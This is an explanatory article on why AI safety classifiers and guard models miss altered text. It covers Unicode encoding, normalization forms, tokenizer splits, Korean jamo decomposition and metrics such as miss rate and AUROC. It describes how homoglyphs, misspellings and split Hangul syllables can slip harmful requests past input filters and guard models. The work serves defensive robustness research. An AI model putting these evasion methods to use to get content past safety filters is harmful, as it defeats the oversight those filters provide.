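# Writing systems and the robustness of AI safety classifiers

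## How text in different scripts reaches a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots and other AI systems use classifiers to check what users send and what the model returns. For example, a classifier should flag a request for help with a crime but not a request for a recipe.

People do not always write in standard form, meaning the usual spelling in the usual script of their language. A Hindi speaker may type Hindi in Latin letters because that is easier on a phone, a Korean teenager may split syllables into separate letters as a joke, and someone trying to get an insult past a moderator may replace a letter with a look-alike. *Altered text* is text that departs from standard form but that human readers can still recognize as the same words. Classifiers often do worse on it, and how text is processed between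 typing and classification helps explain why.

When someone types "The doctor is at the café," the computer stores each character as a number, and each number as one or more bytes. A tokenizer then splits the stored text into numbered pieces called tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and uses these vectors to compute whether to label the text harmful or harmless. A change in how the text is written can affect any of these steps.

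### Scripts

A script is a set of written signs, and it is not the same thing as a language. Unicode, the worldwide numbering of characters, covers scripts and leaves languages aside. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Supported Scripts*, Latin may serve tens or even hundreds of languages, while Hangul typically writes only Korean. Japanese goes the other way and mixes several scripts in one sentence. The main kinds, roughly as the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines them, are these:

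- An **alphabet** has letters for both consonants and vowels. Latin, Greek and Cyrillic are alphabets.
- A **consonant script** (abjad) writes the consonants and leaves most short vowels to the reader. Arabic and Hebrew work this way; the optional vowel marks appear mainly in religious and teaching texts.
- An **Indic syllable script** (abugida) gives each consonant letter a built-in vowel, which added signs can change. In Devanagari, the script of Hindi, क is *ka* and कि is *ki*.
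- **Chinese characters** stand mostly for words or meaningful parts of words.
- **Hangul** is an alphabet whose letters, the jamo, group into square syllable blocks, and Unicode has numbers for the letters as well as for the finished blocks.

### Code points and bytes

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point, written as "U+" followed by a hexadecimal number. Capital A, for example, is U+0041. Nearly all of the web stores code points using an encoding called UTF-8. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) compares UTF-8 to a look-up dictionary: a string of bits leads to a code point, the code point leads to an abstract character, and the font then draws a shape for that character on the screen. A text classifier receives the stored numbers but not the shapes, so two words that look identical to a moderator can be different input to the classifier.

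UTF-8 uses between one and four bytes for each character. The letter A takes one byte, the pound sign two, the euro sign three, and the mathematical double-struck A (𝔸) four. Devanagari letters, Hangul blocks and most Chinese characters take three each. The café sentence has 26 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, but takes 27 bytes because é takes two.

That count assumes that é is a single code point. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, use this letter to show the problem. Unicode allows é as one precomposed character, U+00E9, or as a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). The second version makes the sentence 27 code points and 28 bytes long. The two versions look identical, but ordinary string comparison in Python or C treats them as unequal, so a filter that lists "café" in one form would miss it in the other.

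### Normalization

Normalization is the standard repair. It converts different encodings of the same text to one agreed encoding by fixed Unicode rules. The algorithm, as the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) lays it out, starts by taking every character apart as far as it will go and then puts any accents into a set order. What happens next depends on the form:

- **NFD** stops there, so é becomes e plus accent.
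- **NFC** puts the pieces back together wherever Unicode has a ready-made character, so both versions of é come out as U+00E9.
- **NFKC** does the same as NFC but also replaces characters that are mere variants of others. A circled 1 becomes 1, the joined letter "ﬁ" becomes f and i, and full-width letters become ordinary ones.

NFKC catches far more, but it loses information. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and no later step can recover the original. The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". This matters less for a safety classifier than for a word processor, because the classifier can work on a normalized copy and leave the user's text alone.

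Inconsistent encoding affects some languages more than others. According to *Normalization in HTML and CSS*, a guide from the web-standards body W3C, most keyboards for European languages already produce NFC, but this is less likely for many languages outside Europe. Gorman and Pinter found the problem in professional data too, where a single collection of parsed sentences contained the Hindi word for "flood" in two encodings. When they applied NFKC to the training and test data, a grammar parser's score rose from 87.09 to 87.38. The gain was small and the task was unrelated to safety, but the change took almost no effort.

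Most language models do not normalize their input. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen widely used tokenizers, ten of which apply no normalization, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Qwen-3 and Aya use NFC, TokenMonster uses NFD, and only XGLM uses NFKC. Without normalization, a vocabulary can contain two separate tokens for é, and the model has to learn from examples that they are the same letter.

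### What normalization leaves untouched

Normalization removes differences in encoding but does not undo changes in spelling or script, and most altered text involves one or the other.

*Romanization* is writing a language in Latin letters when its usual script is another. Hindi मैं घर जा रहा हूँ ("I am going home") becomes "main ghar ja raha hoon" or "mai ghar ja rha hu", since there is no single agreed spelling. *Code-mixing* is using words from two or more languages in one message, as in "kal office jaana hai" ("have to go to the office tomorrow"). A *homoglyph* is a character that looks like another but has a different code point, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а. Such pairs exist because scripts share an ancestor, because one borrowed letters from another, or, as the Unicode Consortium notes, because people invented simple shapes such as lines and circles more than once. The Unicode normalization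 form NFKC does not merge these pairs because Unicode treats them as different letters.

Romanization and code-mixing are mostly ordinary usage. Altıntaş and colleagues include romanized Chinese and Farsi in their tests because people with only an English keyboard available write that way. They attribute homoglyphs to copying text between systems and encoding errors as well as malicious input. It is seldom possible to tell from the characters whether a writer meant to disguise a message. A platform that treated every unusual spelling as suspect would catch some evaders and a great many people writing ordinary messages.

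### How a tokenizer cuts a word

With a few exceptions, language models process text in pieces rather than one character at a time. A tokenizer matches the text against a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of pieces, which an algorithm has compiled from a large body of training text. Tokenizers fall into four main families.

**Byte-pair encoding** (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes, joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often in the training text into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. It then splits new text into tokens by applying those joins in the order it learned them. Suppose the joins were t+o, to+r, d+o, do+c and doc+tor, in that order. Applied to "doctor", they build the whole word as one token. In the misspelling "doctro", no t is followed by an o, so the first two joins don't apply, and without "tor" the last one doesn't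 either. The result is four tokens, doc, t, r and o.

**WordPiece** also joins neighbouring pieces, but it picks the join that most increases the probability of the training text. **Unigram** instead starts with a very large set of candidate pieces, each with a probability, and discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. It then normally splits a new word in the most probable way. **Byte-level** tokenizers such as ByT5's learn no vocabulary and pass the raw bytes to the model.

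The name "byte-level" causes some confusion because there is also byte-level BPE, which starts from the 256 possible byte values and then joins them as usual. According to Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, GPT-2's vocabulary consists of those 256 bytes, 50,000 joins and one special token. Because it includes every byte, it can represent any string. mBERT, an older multilingual model that uses WordPiece, cannot. Altıntaş and colleagues show its tokenizer replacing the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") with an "unknown" marker, which gives the model none of the word's meaning, while splitting the misspelling "inekin" into two usable pieces.

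The same researchers give the real cuts for "doctor" and its typo:

| Tokenizer | Family | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | BPE | doctor | doct · ro |
| Llama 3.2 | BPE | doctor | do · ct · ro |
| mBERT | WordPiece | doctor | doc · tro |
| ByT5 | Bytes | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |

In the first three rows, the token that carried the meaning is gone. This does not always happen. Most of the fourteen tokenizers split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", but XGLM's Unigram tokenizer produces "capital" and "l", which keeps the familiar word intact.

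A rare spelling is split into several tokens because all the learned vocabularies favor frequent strings. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that frequent forms dominate these vocabularies, while rare words and smaller languages are represented poorly. Frequency is counted in the tokenizer's own training text, whether or not the spelling is correct, so a tokenizer built from web pages may well have a single token for "teh".

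The number of extra tokens that diacritics add depends heavily on the script. Gorman and Pinter counted the tokens in one Hebrew sentence with and without its optional vowel marks. Llama's tokenizer produced 42 tokens without the marks and 98 with them. Removing the accents from a Spanish sentence reduced the count only from 63 to 62.

The unfamiliarity of the pieces may matter more than their number. *LiteToken* (2026), a paper on cleaning up BPE vocabularies, gives the example of "assembly" mistyped with an extra s, which could turn one common token into "ass" and "sembly". The second piece is so rare that some models have hardly been trained on it. The first is a mild swear word, which suggests that a broken word could cause a false alarm as easily as a miss. Even correctly spelled words can be tokenized in many ways. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) counts 22 different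 GPT-4 tokens across ordinary variants of "strawberry", with and without capitals, leading spaces and punctuation, and every model must learn that all of those sequences represent the same word.

Byte-level models don't break a misspelled word into different subword tokens, since a typo changes a byte or two and leaves the rest in place. However, their token sequences are longer. Altıntaş and colleagues measured 7.72 tokens per Farsi word and 4.40 per English word for ByT5, against an average of 1.54 for mBERT over five languages. Byte-level models are also still affected by encoding differences. For example, é can be stored as a single character or as e plus a combining accent, and the two forms have different bytes.

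### From tokens to a label

Each token number selects one row of a large table, and that row is the token's vector. Training adjusts that row slightly each time the token appears, so it barely changes the vectors of rare tokens.

*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) helps separate the effect of this step from that of tokenization. It compared two small models with the same GPT-2 tokenizer, so typos split words into the same pieces and lengthened the text by about 8 percent in both. One model used an ordinary embedding table. The other computed its vectors from the bytes of each token, so similar spellings got similar vectors. Over 110 pairs of clean and misspelled prompts, the second model's top prediction stayed the same 8.2 percentage points more often. At least part of the damage from a typo therefore arises after tokenization.

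The vectors then pass through the model's layers, which adjust each one based on its neighbours. These layers may or may not combine "do", "ct" and "ro" into the meaning "doctor". A final calculation turns the result into a score, say between 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the text harmful if the score exceeds a threshold.

A developer can put a safety classifier in several places. An **input filter** reads the user's message before the main model answers it, and an **output filter** reads the answer before the user gets it. If someone asks a question in romanized Hindi and the model replies in plain English, only the input filter has to classify nonstandard text. If the model also replies in romanized Hindi, both filters do.

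Either filter can be a simple word list or a small purpose-built classifier, but many developers now use a **guard model**, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Well-known examples are Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. A guard model has its own tokenizer and training history, and it is often much smaller than the model it protects, so the main model may be able to interpret a disguised request that the guard model cannot. This is the dangerous case, because a request that neither model can interpret gets no useful answer and so does little harm.

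A **probe** at least partly avoids that mismatch. It is a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that takes the main model's internal activations (the vectors partway through its layers) as input instead of the text. It therefore starts from whatever information the main model has extracted from the text. However, a probe trained on activations from standard English may not work on those from romanized Bangla.

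### Measuring what a classifier misses

In a hypothetical test, a classifier reads 1,000 messages, 100 harmful and 900 harmless, first in standard form and then as altered text.

| | Standard form | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Harmless messages flagged (of 900) | 45 | 45 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
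| Accuracy | 93.5% | 90.5% |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that the classifier labels harmless, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it labels harmful. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful (80 of 125 in the first column), and recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags (80 of 100). *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and ranges from 0 to 1.

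Altıntaş and colleagues use the *relative accuracy drop*, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on standard form. In this example it is (93.5 − 90.5) ÷ 93.5, or about 3 percent, even though the classifier now misses half of the harmful messages. The drop is small because the 900 harmless messages dominate the calculation. With only 100 harmless messages and the same miss and false-alarm rates, accuracy would fall from 87.5 to 72.5 percent, a relative drop of 17 percent. Anyone comparing published figures should first check the mix of harmful and harmless messages in the test set, and then the miss rate if the researchers give it.

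Unlike all these numbers, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked harmful item scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, with 1 for perfect ordering and 0.5 for guesswork. For example, if three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.89. If altering the text halves every score, AUROC stays the same because the order does, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 goes from missing one of the three harmful messages to missing all of them. Halving the threshold would undo that failure completely. Lowering the threshold would help much less if the alteration had scrambled the order of the scores.

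A classifier may miss more harmful content in altered text for several reasons, each needing a different fix. The tokenizer may split words in unusual places, but this alone doesn't necessarily destroy their meaning. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost only about 3 percent on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test when Chinese text was split into single characters instead of its usual tokens. Other possible causes are character encoding that was not normalized, token vectors that training barely adjusted, a model that recognizes the words but misclassifies the text, and a threshold set for standard English.

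## How Korean syllable blocks are encoded and taken apart

Korean makes these causes easier to separate than most languages do. Each Hangul character contains two or three letters, and Unicode encodes both the whole characters and the individual letters. A writer can split the word 한글 (*hangeul*, the name of the script) into ㅎㅏㄴㄱㅡㄹ without dropping or reordering any letters. A Korean reader can still work out the word, but the tokenizer receives entirely different input. In romanized Hindi, by contrast, the script changes and the spelling varies from writer to writer, so a classifier that fails on it could be failing for several reasons at once.

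### Letters inside a block

Every modern block has a leading consonant and a vowel, and many also have a final consonant. Korean has 14 basic consonants and 10 basic vowels. With doubled and combined letters, there are 19 leading consonants, 21 vowels and 27 finals. The final position has the most options because it also allows consonant pairs, such as the ㄺ in 닭 ("chicken"). A syllable that begins with a vowel sound is written with a silent leading ㅇ, so 아 (*a*) is ㅇ plus ㅏ.

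The vowel determines the layout of a syllable block. According to the Unicode Consortium, a vowel based on a vertical line, such as ㅏ, goes to the right of the leading consonant, and one based on a horizontal line, such as ㅡ, goes below it. Any final consonant goes at the bottom. In 한, the letters ㅎ and ㅏ sit side by side above ㄴ, while in 글, the letters ㄱ, ㅡ and ㄹ are stacked from top to bottom.

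### The composition formula

Unicode lists the modern blocks in South Korean dictionary order: first by leading consonant, then by vowel, then by final. A block's place in that list fixes its code point. Let L, V and T be the positions of the leading consonant, the vowel and the final in their own lists, counting from zero. The Unicode Consortium's rule then comes to this:

code point = 0xAC00 + (L × 21 + V) × 28 + T

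The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, and 0xAC00 is 44,032, the code point of the first block, 가. The multiplier is 28 instead of 27 because T = 0 means there is no final consonant.

For 한, ㅎ is the last of the 19 leading consonants (L = 18), ㅏ is the first vowel (V = 0), and ㄴ is number 4 among the finals (T = 4). That gives (18 × 21 + 0) × 28 + 4 = 10,588. Adding 44,032 gives 54,620, which is U+D55C in hexadecimal. The calculation also runs backwards. Each leading consonant has 21 × 28 = 588 blocks, and 10,588 divided by 588 is 18 with a remainder of 4. Dividing that 4 by 28 gives 0 with a remainder of 4, so L, V and T are again 18, 0 and 4.

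The whole set has 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 blocks. Of these, 399 have no final consonant and 10,773 have one.

Syllables that differ by one letter can have code points that are close together or far apart. 한 is 4 code points from 하 but 10,584 from 간. A program can recover the letters exactly by applying the formula. Ordinary tokenizers don't apply it, so a model has to learn from examples that 한 and 간 share two letters.

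### Three sets of jamo

Unicode encodes the individual letters, the jamo, in three separate sets.

- **Conjoining jamo** combine into blocks. Most consonants have two code points in this set, one for the start of a syllable and one for the end. The letter ㄴ, for example, is U+1102 as an initial and U+11AB as a final. Karlsson (2006), in *Auxiliary character decompositions for supporting Hangul*, calls this "a little coding trick" that makes syllable boundaries simple to find.
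- **Compatibility jamo** stand alone. Each letter has one code point, whatever its position, and the letters stay side by side without joining. Unicode took them over from a Korean national standard, KS X 1001. These are the letters that normally appear when someone types a consonant without a vowel.
- **Half-width jamo** are narrow copies of the compatibility jamo. Some older East Asian encodings had a narrow and a wide version of the same character, and Unicode keeps both so that old text converts without loss.

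The Unicode Consortium's FAQ page *Korean* says that the compatibility and half-width jamo sets exist only to support older encodings and that Korean text does not require them. Moderators of Korean chat still see compatibility jamo constantly.

Input software assembles letters into blocks as the user types, so most typing leaves no loose letters. Some input methods determine from context whether a consonant is an initial or a final. For example, someone who types ㅎ, ㅏ and ㄴ sees 한. If the next key is ㅏ, the ㄴ moves into a new syllable and the text becomes 하나 ("one").

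### What normalization does to each set

The table shows what happens to 한 when it arrives in each of the four possible encodings.

| Input | Code points | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | U+D55C | no change | three conjoining jamo | no change |
| Conjoining jamo | U+1112, U+1161, U+11AB | 한 | no change | 한 |
| Compatibility jamo | U+314E, U+314F, U+3134 | no change | no change | 하 + initial ㄴ |
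| Half-width jamo | U+FFBE, U+FFC2, U+FFA4 | no change | no change | 하 + initial ㄴ |

The first two rows are the Korean counterpart of the two encodings of é. The block and its conjoining jamo should look identical on screen, and NFC turns both into the block. Unicode also has a single code point for a doubled consonant such as the ㄲ in 꽃 ("flower"), but NFC does not build it from two separate ㄱ, as Davis and Shin (2009) point out in *Korean Processing Transformations*, a draft report for the Unicode Consortium. Text with the two separate letters therefore keeps a different encoding even after normalization.

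The NFKC column is less intuitive. NFKC replaces compatibility jamo with conjoining jamo and then composes blocks, so it seems as if it should turn ㅎㅏㄴ back into 한. It doesn't, for the following reason:

1. NFKC replaces each letter according to a fixed table. The Unicode Consortium's *Hangul Compatibility Jamo* (2025) lists the replacements: ㅎ becomes the initial U+1112, ㅏ becomes the vowel U+1161, and ㄴ becomes the initial U+1102.
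2. The composition step joins the initial ㅎ and the vowel. With L = 18, V = 0 and no final, the formula gives U+D558, which is 하.
3. The next character is an initial ㄴ. Composition can add only a final consonant to 하, so the ㄴ stays where it is.

The result is two code points, 하 and a loose ㄴ, so a filter that searches for 한 will not match it. NFKC replaces each letter independently of its neighbours, whereas an input method would have used the context to treat this ㄴ as a final consonant.

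NFKC restores some words. Neither syllable of 나무 ("tree") has a final consonant, so ㄴㅏㅁㅜ comes back as 나무. 사람 ("person") ends in a final consonant, so ㅅㅏㄹㅏㅁ becomes 사라 and a loose ㅁ. Under the Consortium's table, 18 of the 27 finals fail in this way, including all the single consonants. The other nine are pairs such as ㄺ. These cannot begin a syllable, so the table maps them to the final position, and ㄷㅏㄺ comes back as 닭. Single consonants are much more common as finals than these pairs, so Davis and Shin seem right that the compatibility forms "do not normally result in well-formed syllables".

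This behaviour is permanent because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that existing characters normalize the same way in every later version. Karlsson called the results incorrect in 2006 but, because of this guarantee, did not propose changing the standard forms. A developer who wants whole syllables back has to add another step.

### Bytes and tokens

The block 한 is three bytes in UTF-8, ED 95 9C in hexadecimal. Its three conjoining jamo take three bytes each (E1 84 92, E1 85 A1 and E1 86 AB), so the text grows from three bytes to nine, and the two versions have no bytes in common. Compatibility jamo also take nine bytes, or six after NFKC turns them into 하 and a separate ㄴ. The word 한국어 ("the Korean language"), which has three blocks and eight letters, grows from 9 bytes to 24.

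Even in standard form, the bytes of a block do not correspond to its letters. UTF-8 reserves part of every byte for markers, and the first byte of a three-byte character holds only the four highest bits of the code point. All 11,172 blocks therefore begin with one of four bytes. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) tested the effect of this layout by training small models to predict from a stream of bytes where a tokenizer would cut the text. The models could look only one unit ahead. An alternative encoding that drops the markers and puts the lower half of the code point first reduced errors on Korean by 73 percent compared with UTF-8. The result suggests that reading raw bytes does not by itself give a model easy access to Korean letters, though predicting cuts is very different from judging harm.

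Ordinary Korean text consists mostly of whole blocks, so a tokenizer that learns its vocabulary from such text may well have one token for 한국어. A byte-level BPE tokenizer builds that token through a series of joins, starting with pairs such as ED + 95. The conjoining version contains neither of those bytes, so none of these joins apply. If the tokenizer has learned joins for jamo, the word might come out as eight tokens, one per letter. If it has learned none, the word becomes 24 single-byte tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026), which compares tokenization across African languages, raises a similar concern about Ge'ez, the script of Amharic, and about Arabic, where inconsistent normalization could double the number of tokens.

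Decomposed Korean avoids one problem that affects accented Latin letters. Many tokenizers first divide text into chunks, roughly words, and never join tokens across a chunk boundary. According to *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025), some common chunking patterns separate a letter from a combining accent, so the two can never form one token. Unicode classifies conjoining jamo as letters, not combining marks, so patterns that match runs of letters keep them together. A tokenizer could therefore learn tokens for decomposed Korean words if its training text contained enough of them.

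Compatibility jamo differ slightly because some are common online. A tokenizer trained on web pages probably has a token for ㅋ, but that token will have appeared in the model's training data mainly as laughter, not as the first letter of 콩 ("bean"). When someone writes 콩 as ㅋㅗㅇ, the model may receive three familiar tokens that rarely appeared in this order or with this meaning during training.

Including every Korean syllable block would take up more than a third of a 32,000-token vocabulary, so rare blocks may be left out and split into bytes even in standard form. Some researchers avoid this by building Korean representations from jamo, as in *KOMBO* (2026).

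### Which tokenizers normalize first

The fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared differ in whether and how they normalize text. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the documentation for a family of multilingual models, describes one more tokenizer, which applies NFC. This slightly reduced the number of tokens per word. For a reader of Korean, the differences work out like this:

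| Normalization | Tokenizers | 한 in conjoining jamo | 한 in compatibility jamo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 | 9 bytes, three letters | 9 bytes, three letters |
| NFC | Qwen-3, Aya, Salamandra | 3 bytes, same as the block | 9 bytes, three letters |
| NFKC | XGLM | 3 bytes, same as the block | 6 bytes, 하 + initial ㄴ |
| NFD | TokenMonster | 9 bytes, same as the block | 9 bytes, three letters |

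TokenMonster's row may look odd because NFD takes the standard block apart too. The model therefore receives the same, longer text whether the input is the block or its conjoining jamo.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms makes compatibility jamo match the syllable block. Text in conjoining jamo is easy to fix by running NFC before the guard model. Without that step, a guard model built on Llama 3.2 would receive each three-letter syllable as nine unfamiliar bytes, while a main model built on Qwen-3 would receive ordinary blocks.

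There is some disagreement about whether a tokenizer should normalize text at all. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* cites an objection by Dagan and colleagues that normalization is usually irreversible, so the model cannot reproduce the exact text it received. *Salamandra Technical Report* says this is not an issue with NFC. NFC does lose the information about which encoding the writer's device used, but it keeps every visible distinction.

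### Ordinary uses of loose jamo

The most familiar loose letter in Korean is probably ㅋ, which has a *k* sound. People repeat it to write laughter, so ㅋㅋㅋㅋ is roughly equivalent to "hahaha". ㅎㅎ is a softer laugh, and ㅠㅠ is a pair of crying eyes. Writers also shorten common words to the first consonant of each syllable, much like "thx" and "lol" in English. For example, ㄱㅅ stands for 감사 ("thanks") and ㅅㄱ for 수고 ("good work").

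*Phonemizing User-Generated Text* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,497 Korean sentences from online sources and labelled the nonstandard words in them. Of the 3,639 labelled words, 518 are in a category of shortened forms, such as ㅅㄱ, and 458 are in a category of repetitions, such as ㅋㅋㅋㅋ. Together these make up about 27 percent of the labelled words. This shows that loose jamo are a routine part of informal writing. It is not an estimate of how often they occur in Korean messages generally, because some words in the two categories may not consist of loose jamo and the sentences came from sources rich in informal writing.

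Loose letters (jamo) appear in formal writing too. Dictionaries and grammar books use them for incomplete syllables, such as a verb ending that attaches to the previous syllable, and language teachers need them to talk about the letters themselves. A filter that treated loose jamo as a sign of evasion would wrongly flag jokes, thank-you notes and Korean lessons.

An abbreviation such as ㅅㄱ leaves out the vowels, so the reader has to know the expression, whereas a syllable that has been taken apart, such as ㅎㅏㄴ, keeps all its letters. Jeon and colleagues tested how well models convert such words into pronunciation. After training on a pronunciation dictionary, the byte-level model ByT5 made errors on 4.2 percent of the sounds in standard Korean words and 46.2 percent in nonstandard ones. Further training on the researchers' own corpus did not help with the nonstandard words (47.5 percent).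 These figures cover all kinds of nonstandard Korean, including slang written in ordinary blocks, but they fit the view that access to every byte doesn't supply letters the writer left out.

Normalization can damage loose jamo. NFKC turns ㅋㅋㅋ, which represents laughter, into three initial consonants from the conjoining set. These look much the same to a reader, but their code points differ from those of the ㅋㅋㅋ in a model's training text. Neighbouring letters may also merge. The message ㅋㅋㅠㅠ, laughter followed by tears, becomes ㅋ큐ㅠ, and 네ㄳ ("yes, thanks", with "thanks" abbreviated to the consonant pair ㄳ) becomes the meaningless syllable 넧. The Unicode Consortium recommends an invisible separator between letters that should stay apart, but people do not type one in a chat.

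Karlsson proposed keeping compatibility jamo separate, with invisible filler characters in the missing positions. Davis and Shin also described this option but noted that building complete syllables is more useful for many purposes. Their draft rule treats a consonant as a final if another leading consonant follows it, which would restore 한국어 from its eight letters. As worded, however, the rule would leave the ㄴ of ㅎㅏㄴ unattached at the end of a message, where no consonant follows it, and would turn the first two letters of ㅋㅋㅋ, which represents laughter, into finals. A pipeline that restores text to standard form should rejoin words that someone has taken apart but keep the letters of laughter separate. Distinguishing these cases takes some knowledge of Korean words, so Unicode normalization alone is not enough.

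## Four explanations of why classifiers miss altered text

Researchers offer four explanations of why a safety classifier catches a word in standard form and misses it in altered text:

- **Tokenizer view:** the tokenizer breaks the telling word into uninformative pieces.
- **Exposure view:** the classifier never saw such writing in training.
- **Restoration view:** the text arrives in the wrong encoding or script, and software should restore it to standard form first.
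- **Judgement view:** the model recovers the meaning, but its safety judgement does not respond to it.

### A toy classifier

A very small classifier makes the differences easier to see. It has a weight for every token, and it computes a message's score *s* by adding up the weights of the message's tokens and a fixed number called the bias. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) turns the score into a probability of harm. The classifier flags the message if this probability is above 0.5, which happens whenever *s* is above zero.

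In this example, "doctor" stands in for a harmful word with a weight of +4. The bias is −1.5, and the other words in the message have a weight of 0. As in the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, "doctor" is one token and the typo "doctro" is three.

| Telling word in the message | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | −1.5 + 4 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| do · ct · ro | −1.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 | −1.3 | 0.21 |
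| none | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The classifier flags the correct spelling and misses the typo. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch the typo, but a message with nothing suspicious in it already scores 0.18. That leaves a gap of only 0.02, so a few stray weights in a harmless message would cause a false alarm.

People who hold any of the four views could accept these numbers, but they disagree about why the score collapsed and what a developer should change.

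### The tokenizer view

The weight of +4 belongs to a token that is no longer in the input. The classifier instead looks up the rows for "do", "ct" and "ro", which occur in thousands of unrelated words and so provide little evidence of harm. Developers set the tokenizer before they train the model, and every later step has to work with the pieces it produces. Altıntaş and colleagues compared models that differ only in their tokenizers and called tokenization design "the dominant factor" in this kind of robustness. Some researchers call tokenization the root cause of safety failures on respelled text.

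An obvious objection is that models with different tokenizers often score about the same on ordinary benchmarks. Alqahtani and colleagues relay a good reply: over 90 percent of common words are single tokens, so different tokenizers split clean text in much the same way. If that is right, their differences should show up on altered text.

A tokenizer that keeps more of the word the classifier relies on intact would fix this. If it cut the misspelling "doctorr" into "doctor" and "r", the classifier would still count the +4 for "doctor" and flag the message. Switching to single bytes would not be enough on its own. Every letter also appears in harmless words, so no single letter could carry a weight of +4, and the classifier would need further layers to combine letters into words. Alqahtani and colleagues likewise argue that byte-level models move the design problem elsewhere instead of removing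 it.

The view predicts that cutting the same characters differently will change the miss rate, and that the extra misses will come from words whose meaning the model has lost. It would be in trouble if bad cuts turned out to do no harm. *Broken Tokens?* comes close to this result for some models. Its researchers gave three instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) the text of 20 benchmarks, cut either at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters:

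| Model | Performance kept, random cuts | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of the benchmarks measured safety, but the Qwen figures rule out the simplest version of the tokenizer view, in which a model can't recognize a word once the tokenizer breaks it up. The OLMo figures are consistent with a milder version.

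Some models can handle altered text because they recombine the pieces of split words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that a model normally receives as one token, split them in two and traced the pieces through the network. In Llama 2, the recombination starts in one early layer. Attention, which moves information between positions, carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last. The rest of the layer combines this signal with the last piece to form a vector close to that of the whole word. The same division between attention and the rest of the layer appeared in twelve models.

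The process can fail unpredictably. Busigin and Pinter scored each cut by how closely the rebuilt vector matched that of the uncut word, with 1 for a perfect match. "Folder" cut into "fo" and "lder" scored 0.94, but "food" cut into "fo" and "od" scored 0.51. Cutting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked well, and the model went on to predict words such as "technology". Cutting it into "advance" and "d" failed, even though this keeps a whole word intact. The model predicted "raft" and "iet" next, apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word such as "draft" or "diet". Across all the words, the best-scoring fifth of cuts led to the same top prediction as the uncut word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the worst-scoring fifth.

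The model already had a whole-word token for each of these words, but altered text often contains words that have none. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) failed to recover 23 percent of multi-token words from the model's internal state at the word's last token. A safety classifier could therefore miss some words that matter to its decision, even if the model reconstructs most of them.

The tokenizer view is also difficult to turn into advice, because developers can't yet pick a safe tokenizer by counting tokens. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 159 models in nine languages. In two sets of models that differed only in their tokenizers, average performance varied by about 5 percentage points, so the choice of tokenizer mattered. But none of the 29 measures tested, such as the number of tokens per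 word, reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. The study used ordinary benchmarks, so a measure might still work for altered text.

### The exposure view

The classifier learned the weights 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for "do", "ct" and "ro" from its training data. If that data had contained plenty of harmful messages with "doctro", it would have learned to flag the word. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes language models' poor performance on disguised Korean to "insufficient exposure". The experience of human readers supports this explanation, since nobody understands ㄱㅅ as "thanks" without having met it before.

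The repair is to train on altered text, and the toy classifier can learn from it in two ways. It can raise the weights of the three pieces to, say, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3, which add up to 4 and bring the probability for "doctro" back to 0.92. But a harmless message that contains "ct" and "ro" in other words then scores −1.5 + 1.3 + 1.3 = 1.1, a probability of 0.75, and the classifier flags it. A better way is to keep the three weights unchanged and learn an extra weight of +3.8 for the whole sequence do-ct-ro. This catches the typo without the false alarm, although the toy classifier would have to learn "dcotor" separately. Anyone who trains on altered text should therefore measure false alarms as well as misses, and test on spellings that were not in the training data.

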